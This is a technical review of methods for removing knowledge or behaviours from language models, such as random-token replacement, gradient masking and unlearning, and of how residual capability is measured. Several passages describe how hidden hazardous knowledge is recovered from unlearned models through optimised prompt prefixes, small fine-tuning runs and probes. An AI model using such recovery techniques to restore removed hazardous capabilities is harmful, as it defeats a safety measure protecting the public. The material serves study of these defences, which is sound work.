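# Removing Pre-Trained Behaviours from Language Models by Altering Training Data or Masking Gradients, and How Much Capability Remains

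## What does it mean to remove a behaviour, and how is what remains measured?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers choose the documents but not each thing the model learns from them. A model that learns fluent English and cell biology from this text may also learn virology that could help someone build a weapon, private details about real people, and habits of tone or formatting that nobody asked for. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove specific knowledge or behaviours while leaving the rest alone. Some methods withhold or corrupt part of the training text, some control which parts of the network learn from it, and some alter the finished model. The difficulty with all of them is that a model can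 stop showing a capability without having lost it.

### How a model learns from text

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training penalises the model using the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

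The weights, or parameters, are the millions or billions of numbers inside the network that determine how it turns a sequence into probabilities. For each weight, the gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A training step computes the gradients on a batch of text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights store everything the model retains from its training text. As the network processes an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. These change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. After pre-training, fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a smaller, more specialised body of text.

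### What there is to remove, and when

Knowledge, capability and behaviour are different targets for removal. Knowledge means facts, such as those of virology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task, for instance using those facts to plan an experiment. A behaviour is a habit, such as refusing certain requests or writing in bold. A model may have habits it could easily drop and capabilities it rarely uses.

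Most of the evidence is about removing knowledge. Much of it uses WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) points out that the benchmark's biology questions test facts related to biological risk, while the capability itself may also require skills such as using tools. A habit such as using bold type doesn't consist of facts, so a method that works on virology might or might not work on formatting.

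The experimenter always needs two sets of text: forget data, which cover the unwanted capability, and retain data, which cover the capabilities to keep. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain and checked whether removing it also harmed performance in biology, a closely related field. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when the unwanted and wanted capabilities overlap too much, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

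Before training, a developer can change the data by withholding whole documents or only chosen tokens. During training, a developer can set chosen gradients to zero so that forget data update only designated weights, and then delete those weights. Post-hoc unlearning changes a model after training, when it already has the capability. One widely used method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), fine-tunes the model so that its activations on forget data move towards a random vector while its activations on retain data stay roughly the same. Post-hoc unlearning takes little compute, whereas filtering the data requires a new training run for every combination of capabilities a developer wants to offer. Random-token replacement can be both a data change and a form of post-hoc unlearning, because it corrupts the text but can then use it to continue training a model that has already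 learned from the clean version.

### Hiding and removing

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the distinction an exact form. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, and a model has learned it. Now imagine a world in which the right answer was 1949, and run the same training and the same unlearning there. If the unlearning removes the fact, nobody who compares the two sets of final weights can tell which world either came from, apart from the random variation that all training has. In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal requires

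$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the weights still carry a trace of the answer, the method has only hidden it. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training text.

This is a demanding standard, and Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not strictly need it, since making information hard enough to reach might be enough. They ask for more because testers cannot try every attack and so tend to overestimate how hard hidden information is to reach.

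Nobody can compute that mutual information directly for a real network, so experimenters compare the altered model with a reference model trained from scratch without the forget data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls this an oracle model; other papers call it a retain model. Ideally, it has no hidden knowledge of the forget data, and its score shows what to expect from ignorance, which is seldom zero. In practice, filters miss some of the forget data, so a real reference model is never completely ignorant. Reference models also exist only in experiments, because, as *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) observes, a developer who already had one would have no need to unlearn.

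### Loss and the compute ratio

The measure of residual capability that takes the least compute is the loss on forget text that the model has not seen. It works even on small models, whereas exam questions can be uninformative. Rathi and Radford tried medical exam questions on models below 1.8 billion parameters and found that even the unfiltered models were too weak for the scores to be informative.

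Raw differences in loss are hard to read, though. Loss falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so the same gap can stand for a sliver of a training run or for most of it. Roland and colleagues convert loss into a compute ratio to get round this. They train an ordinary model on all the data and evaluate its loss on the forget text about 100 times along the way. Through those points they fit a curve,

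$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

which gives the loss $L$ at training step $s$; $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the fit supplies. Reading the curve backwards turns any loss into a step number. The compute ratio is the step that matches the altered model's final loss, divided by the step that matches the ordinary model's final loss.

As an invented example, suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.50 on virology text, while the altered model ends at 2.68. If the ordinary model passed 2.68 at step 50,000, the compute ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1.0 would mean no removal. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0 = 0$, which fit these figures, doubling the training lowers the loss by only about 7%, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

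Rathi and Radford express the same idea as a slowdown. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the compute, which is a 7,000-fold slowdown, or a ratio of about 0.00014. On the invented curve above, that ratio would correspond to a loss of about 6.1, which the ordinary model reaches after about 14 steps. Rathi and Radford interpolated between measured points on logarithmic scales instead of fitting a formula, so their figure measures the same kind of quantity as those of Roland and colleagues but is not precisely comparable with them.

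A model can score well above zero on the ratio without having seen any of the removed material. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues trained small models without any stories about deadlines, and those models still reached a ratio of 0.65 on such stories, presumably because predicting them is mostly a matter of predicting simple English. A method that scored 0.65 there would have done as well as withholding the data. The ratio is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio on withheld virology fell, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the withheld material in absolute terms, which is surely what matters to someone worried about misuse.

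A high loss can also be misleading. Rathi and Radford found that RMU left their models with a much higher loss on medical text than data filtering did. But when they fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text, the RMU model needed only a thirteenth as many tokens as the most thoroughly filtered model to match the ordinary model.

### Questions, answers and probes

Multiple-choice accuracy is easier to interpret than loss, because guessing among four options scores 25%. But a model can beat guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a 1,076-question version that scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side.

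The scoring method also affects how much knowledge appears to remain. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an attack that places an optimised string of tokens before each question to an unlearned model. Under this attack, the model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when they took its most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when they had it write the answer out. A reader who saw only the first score would conclude that most of the knowledge was still there.

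Free-form answers are closer to real use, but they have to be graded. A common shortcut is to count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, though a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested such measures on 30 models that had trained on a set of target facts and 30 that had not. Word overlap separated the two groups with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which repeats the tests on models that handle images and text, reports better results for word overlap but notes that they may depend on how closely the model's wording follows the reference. Rathi and Radford instead had another language model grade answers to health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness.

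One answer per question may also be too few. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked models questions about invented authors and checked whether the responses implied the correct answer. With one response per question, unlearning with RMU lowered the leakage score from 26.7 to 17.4. But with 64 sampled responses, the RMU model scored 96.7, above the 84.3 of the model before unlearning.

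Linear probes bypass the model's output. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect whether they contain, for instance, the answer to a question. Probes can overstate or understate what a model retains. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models score poorly even though attackers can still extract the knowledge with the right prompts. A linear probe detects only what is present in the activations, which may not include everything the weights store. A stronger probe finds more. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output layer on each layer's activations, so that the probe could write whole answers. When asked for the year of a party described in a news story, one unlearned model answered 2004, but the probe on an earlier layer gave the correct answer, 2005.

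Tests can also make the opposite error and indicate knowledge that a model lacks. Rathi and Radford found that linear probes on their filtered models distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model. They suspect that the filtered models only separate tokens they were trained on from tokens they were not, which does not require medical knowledge.

### Relearning tests

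A relearning test fine-tunes the altered model and measures how quickly the capability returns. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, then rose to 62.4% after fine-tuning on five samples of retain data. Five samples of other material could not have taught the model that much biology. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports similar recovery in models whose accuracy on the forget questions had dropped to 0%. Fine-tuning on a small share of those questions brought back answers to the others, and in most of the models even harmless data brought back some knowledge.

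A model may learn from the test itself rather than recall what it learned before. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the set of invented authors, on questions about some of those authors, and its accuracy rose on questions about others. It had nothing to remember, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions. Optimised prompts may also supply the answers, since Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits and that the answers behind a 55% score on the biology questions take about 1,430.

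Deeb and Roger answer the objection by choosing facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on four fifths and test it on the rest. For knowledge from pre-training, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy after every unlearning method they tried. As a check, they fine-tuned a model on random birthdays it had never seen, and its accuracy on the held-out birthdays was no more than 31.2%. The test could still miss facts that a method hides separately, each in a different part of the network. It also doesn't suit capabilities such as coding, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

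Tests for a remaining capability must therefore rely mainly on how fast a model relearns it, and that speed means little without a comparison. Any model will learn virology from enough virology text, even one that had no virology in its training data. Roland and colleagues therefore give every model the same 512 sequences of forget data, about half a million tokens, and record the best result each one reaches. Dorna and colleagues compare an unlearned model's rate of relearning with that of the never-trained reference model. If the altered model relearns faster, some of the capability was still in its weights.

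## What happens when selected tokens are replaced with random ones and training continues?

Random-token replacement is meant to remove a capability by training the model on wrong text. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. A developer collects sentences that state the fact, replaces "1948" in each with a random token, such as "lantern", "seven" or a semicolon, and continues training. Since no replacement is more likely than any other, the model minimises its average loss by giving every token equal probability. In experiments, this weakens the model's predictions on the text used for training. The model also stops answering new questions on the same subject in some tasks but not others, and probes can often still recover the answers from its activations.

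### The procedure

Replacing every token in the forget documents damages the model's grammar along with the targeted knowledge, because most of the tokens, even in a virology article, are ordinary English. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) makes a similar argument about gradients, that names and attributes drive forgetting while structural words mostly add noise to the update. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) trains a simple linear scorer on the model's activations during unlearning. The scorer gives a token a high score if lowering the forget loss on it does not conflict with good performance on the retain data. Both methods address unlearning in general, but random-token replacement also requires choosing which tokens to target.

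Any method of selecting tokens will miss some that matter. To test the effect of such gaps, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, masked a random share of the tokens in each forget document. They then unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B using either RMU or NPO (negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability the model gives to forget text). Forgetting on the WMDP benchmark held up until about 30% of the tokens were masked, then weakened noticeably. They suggest that the most informative words usually survive light masking. The 30% figure may not apply to random-token replacement, since neither RMU nor NPO trains the model to predict random tokens.

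Replacement tokens can be drawn uniformly or by word frequency. A uniform draw gives every token in the vocabulary the same chance, so most replacements are rare fragments that look nothing like English. A draw by word frequency picks "the" far more often than "lantern", so the model still assigns higher probability to common words.

The developer then mixes the corrupted text with ordinary text, because training on random tokens alone would soon damage the model's other predictions. *YNU at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Chen, Luo and Tang, 2025) describes a system called STAT that alternates between one forget example with random tokens and one unaltered retain example. In the paper's tests, alternating converged faster than training on all the forget data before the retain data.

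Finally, training continues for several passes over the mixture, and the replacements should change between passes. If "lantern" replaces the date in every pass, the model can memorise it as the World Health Organization's founding date, and this new false fact hides the real date.

### What a random target does to a prediction

A language model gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

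$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the target is token $y$, the loss is $-\ln p_y$. Its gradient with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i - 1$ for the target itself and $p_i$ for every other token. When the target is a uniform random draw, each token is the target with probability $1/V$, so the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\right] = p_i - \frac{1}{V}.$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient. On average, this lowers the logits of tokens with probability above $1/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, and raises the others. The average gradient is zero when every token has probability $1/V$, which gives a loss of $\ln V$.

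In a simple example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives the true token a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The average loss on random targets is $-\frac{1}{4}(\ln 0.7 + 3\ln 0.1) = 1.82$. The gradient with respect to the logits is 0.45 for the true token and −0.15 for each of the others. The table shows what happens if each step subtracts the current gradient directly from the logits.

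| Step | Probability of the true token | Loss on random targets | Loss on the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.59 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.48 | 0.78 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The training loss falls towards $\ln 4 = 1.39$ while the loss on the original text rises to the same value. For vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the limits would be about 10.4 and 11.8. This calculation covers only the effect on one prediction, because a real update changes weights rather than logits, and those weights also affect many other predictions.

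Uniform guessing is also a strange target for a model meant to resemble one that never saw the forget data. Such a model would not know when the World Health Organization was founded, but it would still expect a year after "dates from". *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Yao, Chien and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example, a passage that appears once in the data to forget and once in the data to keep. A model retrained on the kept data should predict that passage well, so random guessing would be wrong.

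If replacement tokens are sampled by frequency instead of uniformly, so that token $i$ is chosen with probability $q_i$, the average gradient becomes $p_i - q_i$, where $p_i$ is the model's predicted probability for that token. This average reaches zero when the model's predictions match $q$. With four tokens whose frequencies are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss settles at 1.28, compared with 1.39 for uniform sampling. The model then predicts each token according to how common it is, but still ignores the sentence.

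Replacing a token only some of the time has a much weaker effect than one might expect. Suppose that the true distribution at a position is $P$ and that a uniform random token takes its place with probability $r$. The best prediction is then

$$p_i^{*} = (1-r)\,P_i + \frac{r}{V}.$$

The tokens keep their original ranking by probability for any $r$ below 1. If half the copies of a sentence still contain 1948, the best prediction gives 1948 a probability of about one half and divides the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. A model that outputs its most probable answer would still always be right. So a few uncorrupted copies in the retain data, or in documents that the selection missed, could preserve the fact.

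Training can aim for the same uniform predictions without drawing random tokens. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to maximise the entropy of its predictions on forget text. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it reaches its maximum of $\ln V$ when every token is equally likely. Maximising entropy directly avoids the noise of single draws, each of which raises the probability of one arbitrary token. *BLADE* (2026) adds a cut-off, so that a position stops contributing to the gradient once its entropy reaches a chosen fraction of $\ln V$. It argues that pushing further would disturb parts of the network that other predictions share, for no benefit.

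### Gradient ascent and loss masking

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step on the true token, so the loss rises. Its push on the true token's logit has size $1 - p_y$. In the four-token example, this starts at 0.3, less than the 0.45 from random targets, but grows to 0.9 when the token's probability falls to 0.1 and to 0.99 when it falls to 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped predicting, while the push from random targets shrinks as the prediction flattens. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point.

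Gradient ascent also sets no target for the probability it removes. Each of the other logits rises in proportion to the probability its token already has, so the most probable alternative gains most. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the probability may move to a synonym and leave the prediction as sharp as before. For example, a model trained not to predict "doctor" may predict "physician" instead. Uniform random targets avoid this because they penalise any token that is more probable than the rest.

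With loss masking, the model still reads the token, but the gradient for predicting it is zero. If the model gave "1948" a probability of 0.7 before, it will still do so afterwards, unless updates from other text change it. Loss masking can prevent a model from learning to produce something during pre-training, but it cannot erase a prediction that already exists. Even in pre-training, the model may learn a good deal from the masked tokens, since it uses them to predict the words that follow. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate)* (2025) uses this to train models that recognise toxic text without becoming more likely to write it.

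### The same token as context

Each token in a training text is both a target, which the model learns to predict from the tokens before it, and an input, which the model uses to predict the tokens after it. Replacing a token in the file corrupts both. In code, the inputs and targets are separate lists, so a developer can easily put the random token in only one of them.

In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-large from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text with about 10% of the tokens replaced. In one run the replacements appeared only as targets, in another only as context, and in a third as both. They also compared random replacements with predictable ones, which a small language model chose to fit the preceding words. A clean model's average loss was 17.4 on the random tokens, 6.6 on the predictable ones and 4.0 on the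 originals.

Random tokens did more harm as targets than as context. On 99.6% of 19,531 held-out passages, the model with random tokens only in its context predicted clean text better than the model with random tokens only in its targets. With predictable replacements, the order reversed on 95.1% of the passages. A plausible wrong word is easy to learn as a target, but as context it gives the model wrong information about what comes next. The researchers also continued training Qwen3 models that were already pre-trained, which is a closer match to unlearning. There too, random replacement did more harm than predictable replacement as a target, and less as context.

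These experiments measured the harm to general text, not the loss of a chosen capability, but their results are consistent with the derivation above on where to put the random token. To flatten the prediction of "1948", training should give the model the original sentence up to that point and a random token as the target. Yao and colleagues define their version this way, with clean context before every random target. STAT replaces the whole answer to a question with random tokens. If it trains on that answer as an ordinary sequence, as its loss function suggests, only the first random token directly follows clean text. Each later one follows other random tokens, so the model mostly learns to predict random tokens after random tokens.

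The GPT-2 experiments also show that masking the loss on a token does little about its effect as context for later predictions. Yuan, Lin and colleagues knew exactly which positions held a predictable replacement and masked the loss at all of them, but this undid none of the harm. Marking the same positions in the model's input, so that later predictions could discount those tokens, undid about 40% of it.

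### Does the forgetting spread to new examples?

The derivation applies to positions in the training text, but a developer who wants to remove a skill needs the effect to extend to questions outside the forget data. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*. They converted a range of standard tests to two-choice questions. For each test, they fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, then fine-tuned it again on the same questions with random answers, redrawn on every pass. If the skill disappeared, accuracy on new questions should fall to 50%.

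It did on several tests but barely moved on others. The table shows some of the results for random-answer training on 100 and 1,000 questions.

| Test | What it asks | Accuracy after 100 | Accuracy after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.77 | 0.50 |
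| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The researchers stopped each run as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%, so scores of exactly 0.50 show that accuracy reached chance at some point, not that it would have stayed there. The results also do not divide neatly into language skills that disappear and common-sense or science knowledge that survives. RTE and MultiNLI contain the same kind of question, yet one fell to chance and the other stayed at 0.79. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of examples is not the main explanation, which seems right overall, though BoolQ fell from 0.77 to 0.50 when the number rose from 100 to 1,000.

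Difficulty did not explain the differences either, although the model forgot the harder science questions and kept the easier ones. Forgetting spread somewhat more on tests where the model had initially been less confident or where the questions produced similar activations. Both relationships were weak, and neither helped predict which individual questions the model would forget.

Training a model on random answers to one test often lowered its scores on another. Models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly, but did no better than guessing on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Across all the pairs of tests, how much a model forgot depended more on the test used to measure forgetting than on the one used for training. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove one skill and leave the rest alone. The pattern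 was broadly the same in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and when the answers were always wrong instead of random.

Even where accuracy fell to chance, the models retained the skill internally. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on activations near the end of the network to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The probes worked about as well after the random-answer training as before it, so the training had changed the models' answers more than their internal computations.

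These tests are a mild form of random-token replacement, since each target was one of two sensible answers instead of any token in the vocabulary. Sampling targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary would push harder against the correct answer. But nothing in the derivation suggests that the effect would generalize more reliably to new questions, and it would probably do more damage to the model's language.

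### Unlearning text from pre-training

Yao and colleagues tested the full-vocabulary version on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model whose developers had given them a sample of its pre-training data. They tried to make it forget 500 scientific papers, 2,000 code files and 100 books, using seven methods that included random targets and gradient ascent. Retraining the model without this text would have cost too much, so they measured how well the original model predicted new text of the same kind. They then adjusted each method, aiming for a model that predicted the text to be forgotten about as well as the original predicted the new text.

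The results are given as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. The original model's perplexity was 2.40 on the code files and 3.42 on unseen code. Training on random targets raised its perplexity on the code files to 3.12. On the books, perplexity rose from 7.62 to 10.19, very close to the goal of 10.11. There was little to forget in the papers, since the model already predicted unseen papers almost as well as those it had trained on.

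Loss on the code files rose from 0.88 to 1.14, far below the value above 10 at which predictions become uniform. Yao and colleagues deliberately stopped short of that point by using a single pass over the forget data, because they note that training on random targets until convergence often does serious damage to the model. The method depends on stopping early, much as gradient ascent does, and both were sensitive to the learning rate and the number of steps.

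Training on random targets also reduced capability more than gradient ascent did on the code files. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the original model solved 27, compared with 18 after training on random targets and 24 after gradient ascent. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 33.6% to 29.5% with random targets but rose to 35.1% with gradient ascent. The HumanEval gap is only six problems, but the mathematics scores also favour gradient ascent. On the books, random targets again led to a lower mathematics score than gradient ascent, though neither method changed the programming score.

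The researchers also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data and would score 50% by chance. On the code files, the attack scored 81.9% against the original model, 80.6% after random targets and 74.3% after gradient ascent. The model's average prediction had worsened, but the attack still recognised the files nearly as well as before. On the books, the score fell further, from 74.0% to 63.7%.

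The main advantage of training on random targets is that it takes little computation. For a forget set of 2,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, Yao and colleagues estimate that it takes less than 1/300,000 of the computation needed to retrain Yi-6B. But they did not run a relearning test, so their results give little evidence of how quickly the model could regain what it had lost.

### STAT at SemEval 2025

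SemEval is an annual series of language-processing competitions. In its 2025 unlearning task, entrants received models that had memorised invented stories, fake biographies with personal details, and some real documents from their training data. They had to make the models forget part of each collection. STAT came third among the 7-billion-parameter entries and seventh among the 1-billion-parameter entries.

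The final score is the average of three numbers. On the larger model, STAT scored 0.834 for forgetting and retaining the right text, 0.139 on a membership test where higher is better, and 0.436 on MMLU, a broad exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. Plain gradient ascent scored 0, 0.912 and 0.269. STAT kept far more capability. Gradient ascent had evidently ruined the model, which did well on the membership test because it handled all text too poorly for the training text to stand out.

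Its low membership score could mean that the model still predicted the forgotten text unusually well, or that it predicted the text unusually badly. The second is quite possible after training on uniform random tokens, because this training is meant to make the model more uncertain about the text than if it had never seen it. An attacker could then recognise the forgotten documents by how badly the model predicts them.

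Chen and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the replacement, using the smaller model. Uniform random tokens scored 0.952 for forgetting and retaining, tokens sampled from the model's likely predictions scored 0.922, and fluent replacement answers from another language model scored 0.632. Chen and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that the score relies on word overlap, and a fluent replacement may keep much of the original's phrasing. The results also fit the finding that predictable replacements do less damage as targets. Answering with gibberish would also improve a model's score. The competition did not test whether the forgotten text came back after fine-tuning.

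### Generic names instead of random tokens

An earlier method avoided gibberish by choosing replacements that make sense. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a version of Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They replaced names and invented terms with generic ones. Hogwarts, for instance, might become an ordinary school of magic. They then took the model's predictions for the generic version of each passage and used them as training targets for the original. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books to find which predictions became stronger, and lowered those predictions in the targets.

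This method keeps the context intact and changes the targets, as the cleaner form of random-token replacement does, but the model learns different predictions. After reading "Harry went up to", it should predict what would follow any boy's name. That is much closer than a uniform guess to what a reference model never trained on the books would predict. However, the developer has to know in advance which terms are specific to the books and find a suitable substitute for each. This is feasible for a fictional world with its own vocabulary. It is harder for virology, whose specialised terms also appear in ordinary biology, and harder still for a habit such as writing in bold, which has no special vocabulary.

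More natural targets do not guarantee removal. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 unlearning methods, including this one, on rephrased questions and on questions that followed logically from the forgotten facts. It reports that the methods generally failed to make models forget beyond the exact wording of the training examples, and that target facts were still present in the models' middle layers. The paper's own method, PERMU, corrupts the context to find a better target. It adds noise to the model's internal representation of a name to identify which predictions depend on that name, then trains the model to make those predictions less likely.

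### Corruption across the whole training text

In two 2026 studies, scattering random tokens through all of a model's training text often improved the model, even though random tokens may also erase what a model knows. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. Without corruption, its loss on new text reached a minimum of 4.015 on the 16th pass and then rose as the model overfitted. When they replaced a random 15% of the input tokens on each pass, the loss reached a lower minimum of 3.841 on the 28th pass. Replacing 5% of the tokens also helped, but less.

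The model always had to predict the original token, even where its input contained a random one, so nothing pushed its predictions towards uniform guessing. The noise acted as a regulariser by discouraging the model from relying too closely on exact sequences that would never recur. The result shows the effect of corrupting context without targeting a particular capability, but it doesn't show the effect of training on random targets.

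Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, work out why this happens in a simplified language where each token depends only on the one before it. Suppose that a replacement occurs with probability $r$, that token $c$ has frequency $\pi(c)$ in the text, and that the noise draws it with probability $q(c)$. A model that reads $c$ cannot be sure that it is genuine. The probability that it is genuine is

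$$\alpha_c = \frac{(1-r)\,\pi(c)}{(1-r)\,\pi(c) + r\,q(c)},$$

and the best prediction is $\alpha_c P_c + (1-\alpha_c)\,\pi$, where $P_c$ is the correct prediction after a genuine $c$. Corrupted context therefore pulls predictions towards overall word frequencies, and corrupted targets pull them towards the distribution of the noise.

The choice between uniform and frequency-based draws matters here too. If the noise follows word frequency and $r$ is 0.15, every token is genuine with probability 0.85. If the draws are instead uniform over a vocabulary of 10,000, a word that makes up 1% of the text is genuine with probability 0.998, but a word that appears once in 100,000 tokens is genuine with probability only 0.36. Uniform noise would therefore mainly weaken the influence of rare words such as names and technical terms, which carry most of the specialised knowledge. Shin and Kim point out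 that the effect is smaller in real text, because many of the random tokens never otherwise occur there and the model can recognise them as noise.

The experiments also show that a model can have a lower loss on new text and still retain more of its training text. On two of three artificial sources with different levels of predictability, replacing 15% of the input tokens reduced the rise in loss from overfitting by about 60%, but the models reproduced more of their 50-token training passages word for word than models trained without replacement. On real text, replacement lowered the final loss on nine of ten collections, all except a highly repetitive set of census records. The increase in verbatim recall is more relevant to someone who wants a model to forget particular documents.

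### Comparison with gradient masking

No published experiment appears to have set out to compare random-token replacement with gradient masking on the same pre-trained language model. In the closest work, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used gradient masking to move hazardous knowledge in already pre-trained models into parts that they could delete. They compared the outcome with nine unlearning methods, and RMU was the strongest competing method in the results they emphasise. Earlier work on gradient masking, such as *Gradient routing*, compared it with RMU and data filtering.

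The existing figures can't be used to rank the methods. Yao and colleagues made a single pass over the forget data, with a learning rate chosen to bring performance on that data close to performance on unseen text. The STAT experiments used ten passes, on models that had already memorised the material. A fair comparison would start from one model, use the same forget and retain data, and match the methods on how much they reduce general capability. It would then give each altered model the same relearning test. It should also include a combined method, since a developer can train on random targets while using a gradient mask to restrict which weights change.

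## Why can a capability survive when the outputs no longer show it?

Training on random answers sometimes reduced a model's accuracy to chance, even though probes could still recover the right answers from its activations. This is probably because the training loss depends only on the model's outputs. Gradient descent tends to change the weights only as much as needed to lower that loss, and keeping a capability from affecting the outputs usually takes a much smaller change than removing it.

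### Why a small change is enough

Unlearning starts from a trained model, and many settings of the model's weights would produce the desired outputs. Some of these settings remove the capability, while others leave it intact but blocked. Gradient descent moves away from the starting weights in small steps and stops when the loss no longer falls, so it tends to end at a solution near where it began. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, note that fine-tuning often uses a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than pre-training, which makes the steps even smaller.

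A toy model makes the effect visible. Suppose a network stores 1,000 facts, each in its own weight $k_i$, and all of them reach the output through one shared weight $g$, which acts as a gate. The output for fact $i$ is $y_i = g\,k_i$, and every weight starts at 1. Training then pushes all the outputs towards zero with the loss $L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i y_i^2$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \sum_i y_i k_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i} = y_i\, g.$$

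At the start, the gradient is 1,000 for the gate and 1 for each fact's weight $k_i$, because every fact contributes to the gate's gradient but only one contributes to the gradient of each $k_i$. If the steps are small enough, $\sum_i k_i^2 - g^2$ stays constant at 999 during training. When the outputs reach zero, the gate is at 0 and each $k_i$ is still at 0.9995. All the gradients are then zero, so further training would change nothing.

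Closing the gate moves the weights a distance of 1, while erasing every fact would move them $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. Retraining the toy model on 800 of the 1,000 facts until their outputs return to 1 reopens the gate, which also brings the outputs for the 200 facts left out of retraining back to 0.999.

In practice, unlearning usually also uses retain data, and closing a gate that all knowledge passes through would ruin performance on that data. The simplest solution is then a mechanism that detects forget text and scrambles or blocks the answer, which does not require changing the weights that store the knowledge. The toy model only suggests what to look for, because real networks are less neatly organized.

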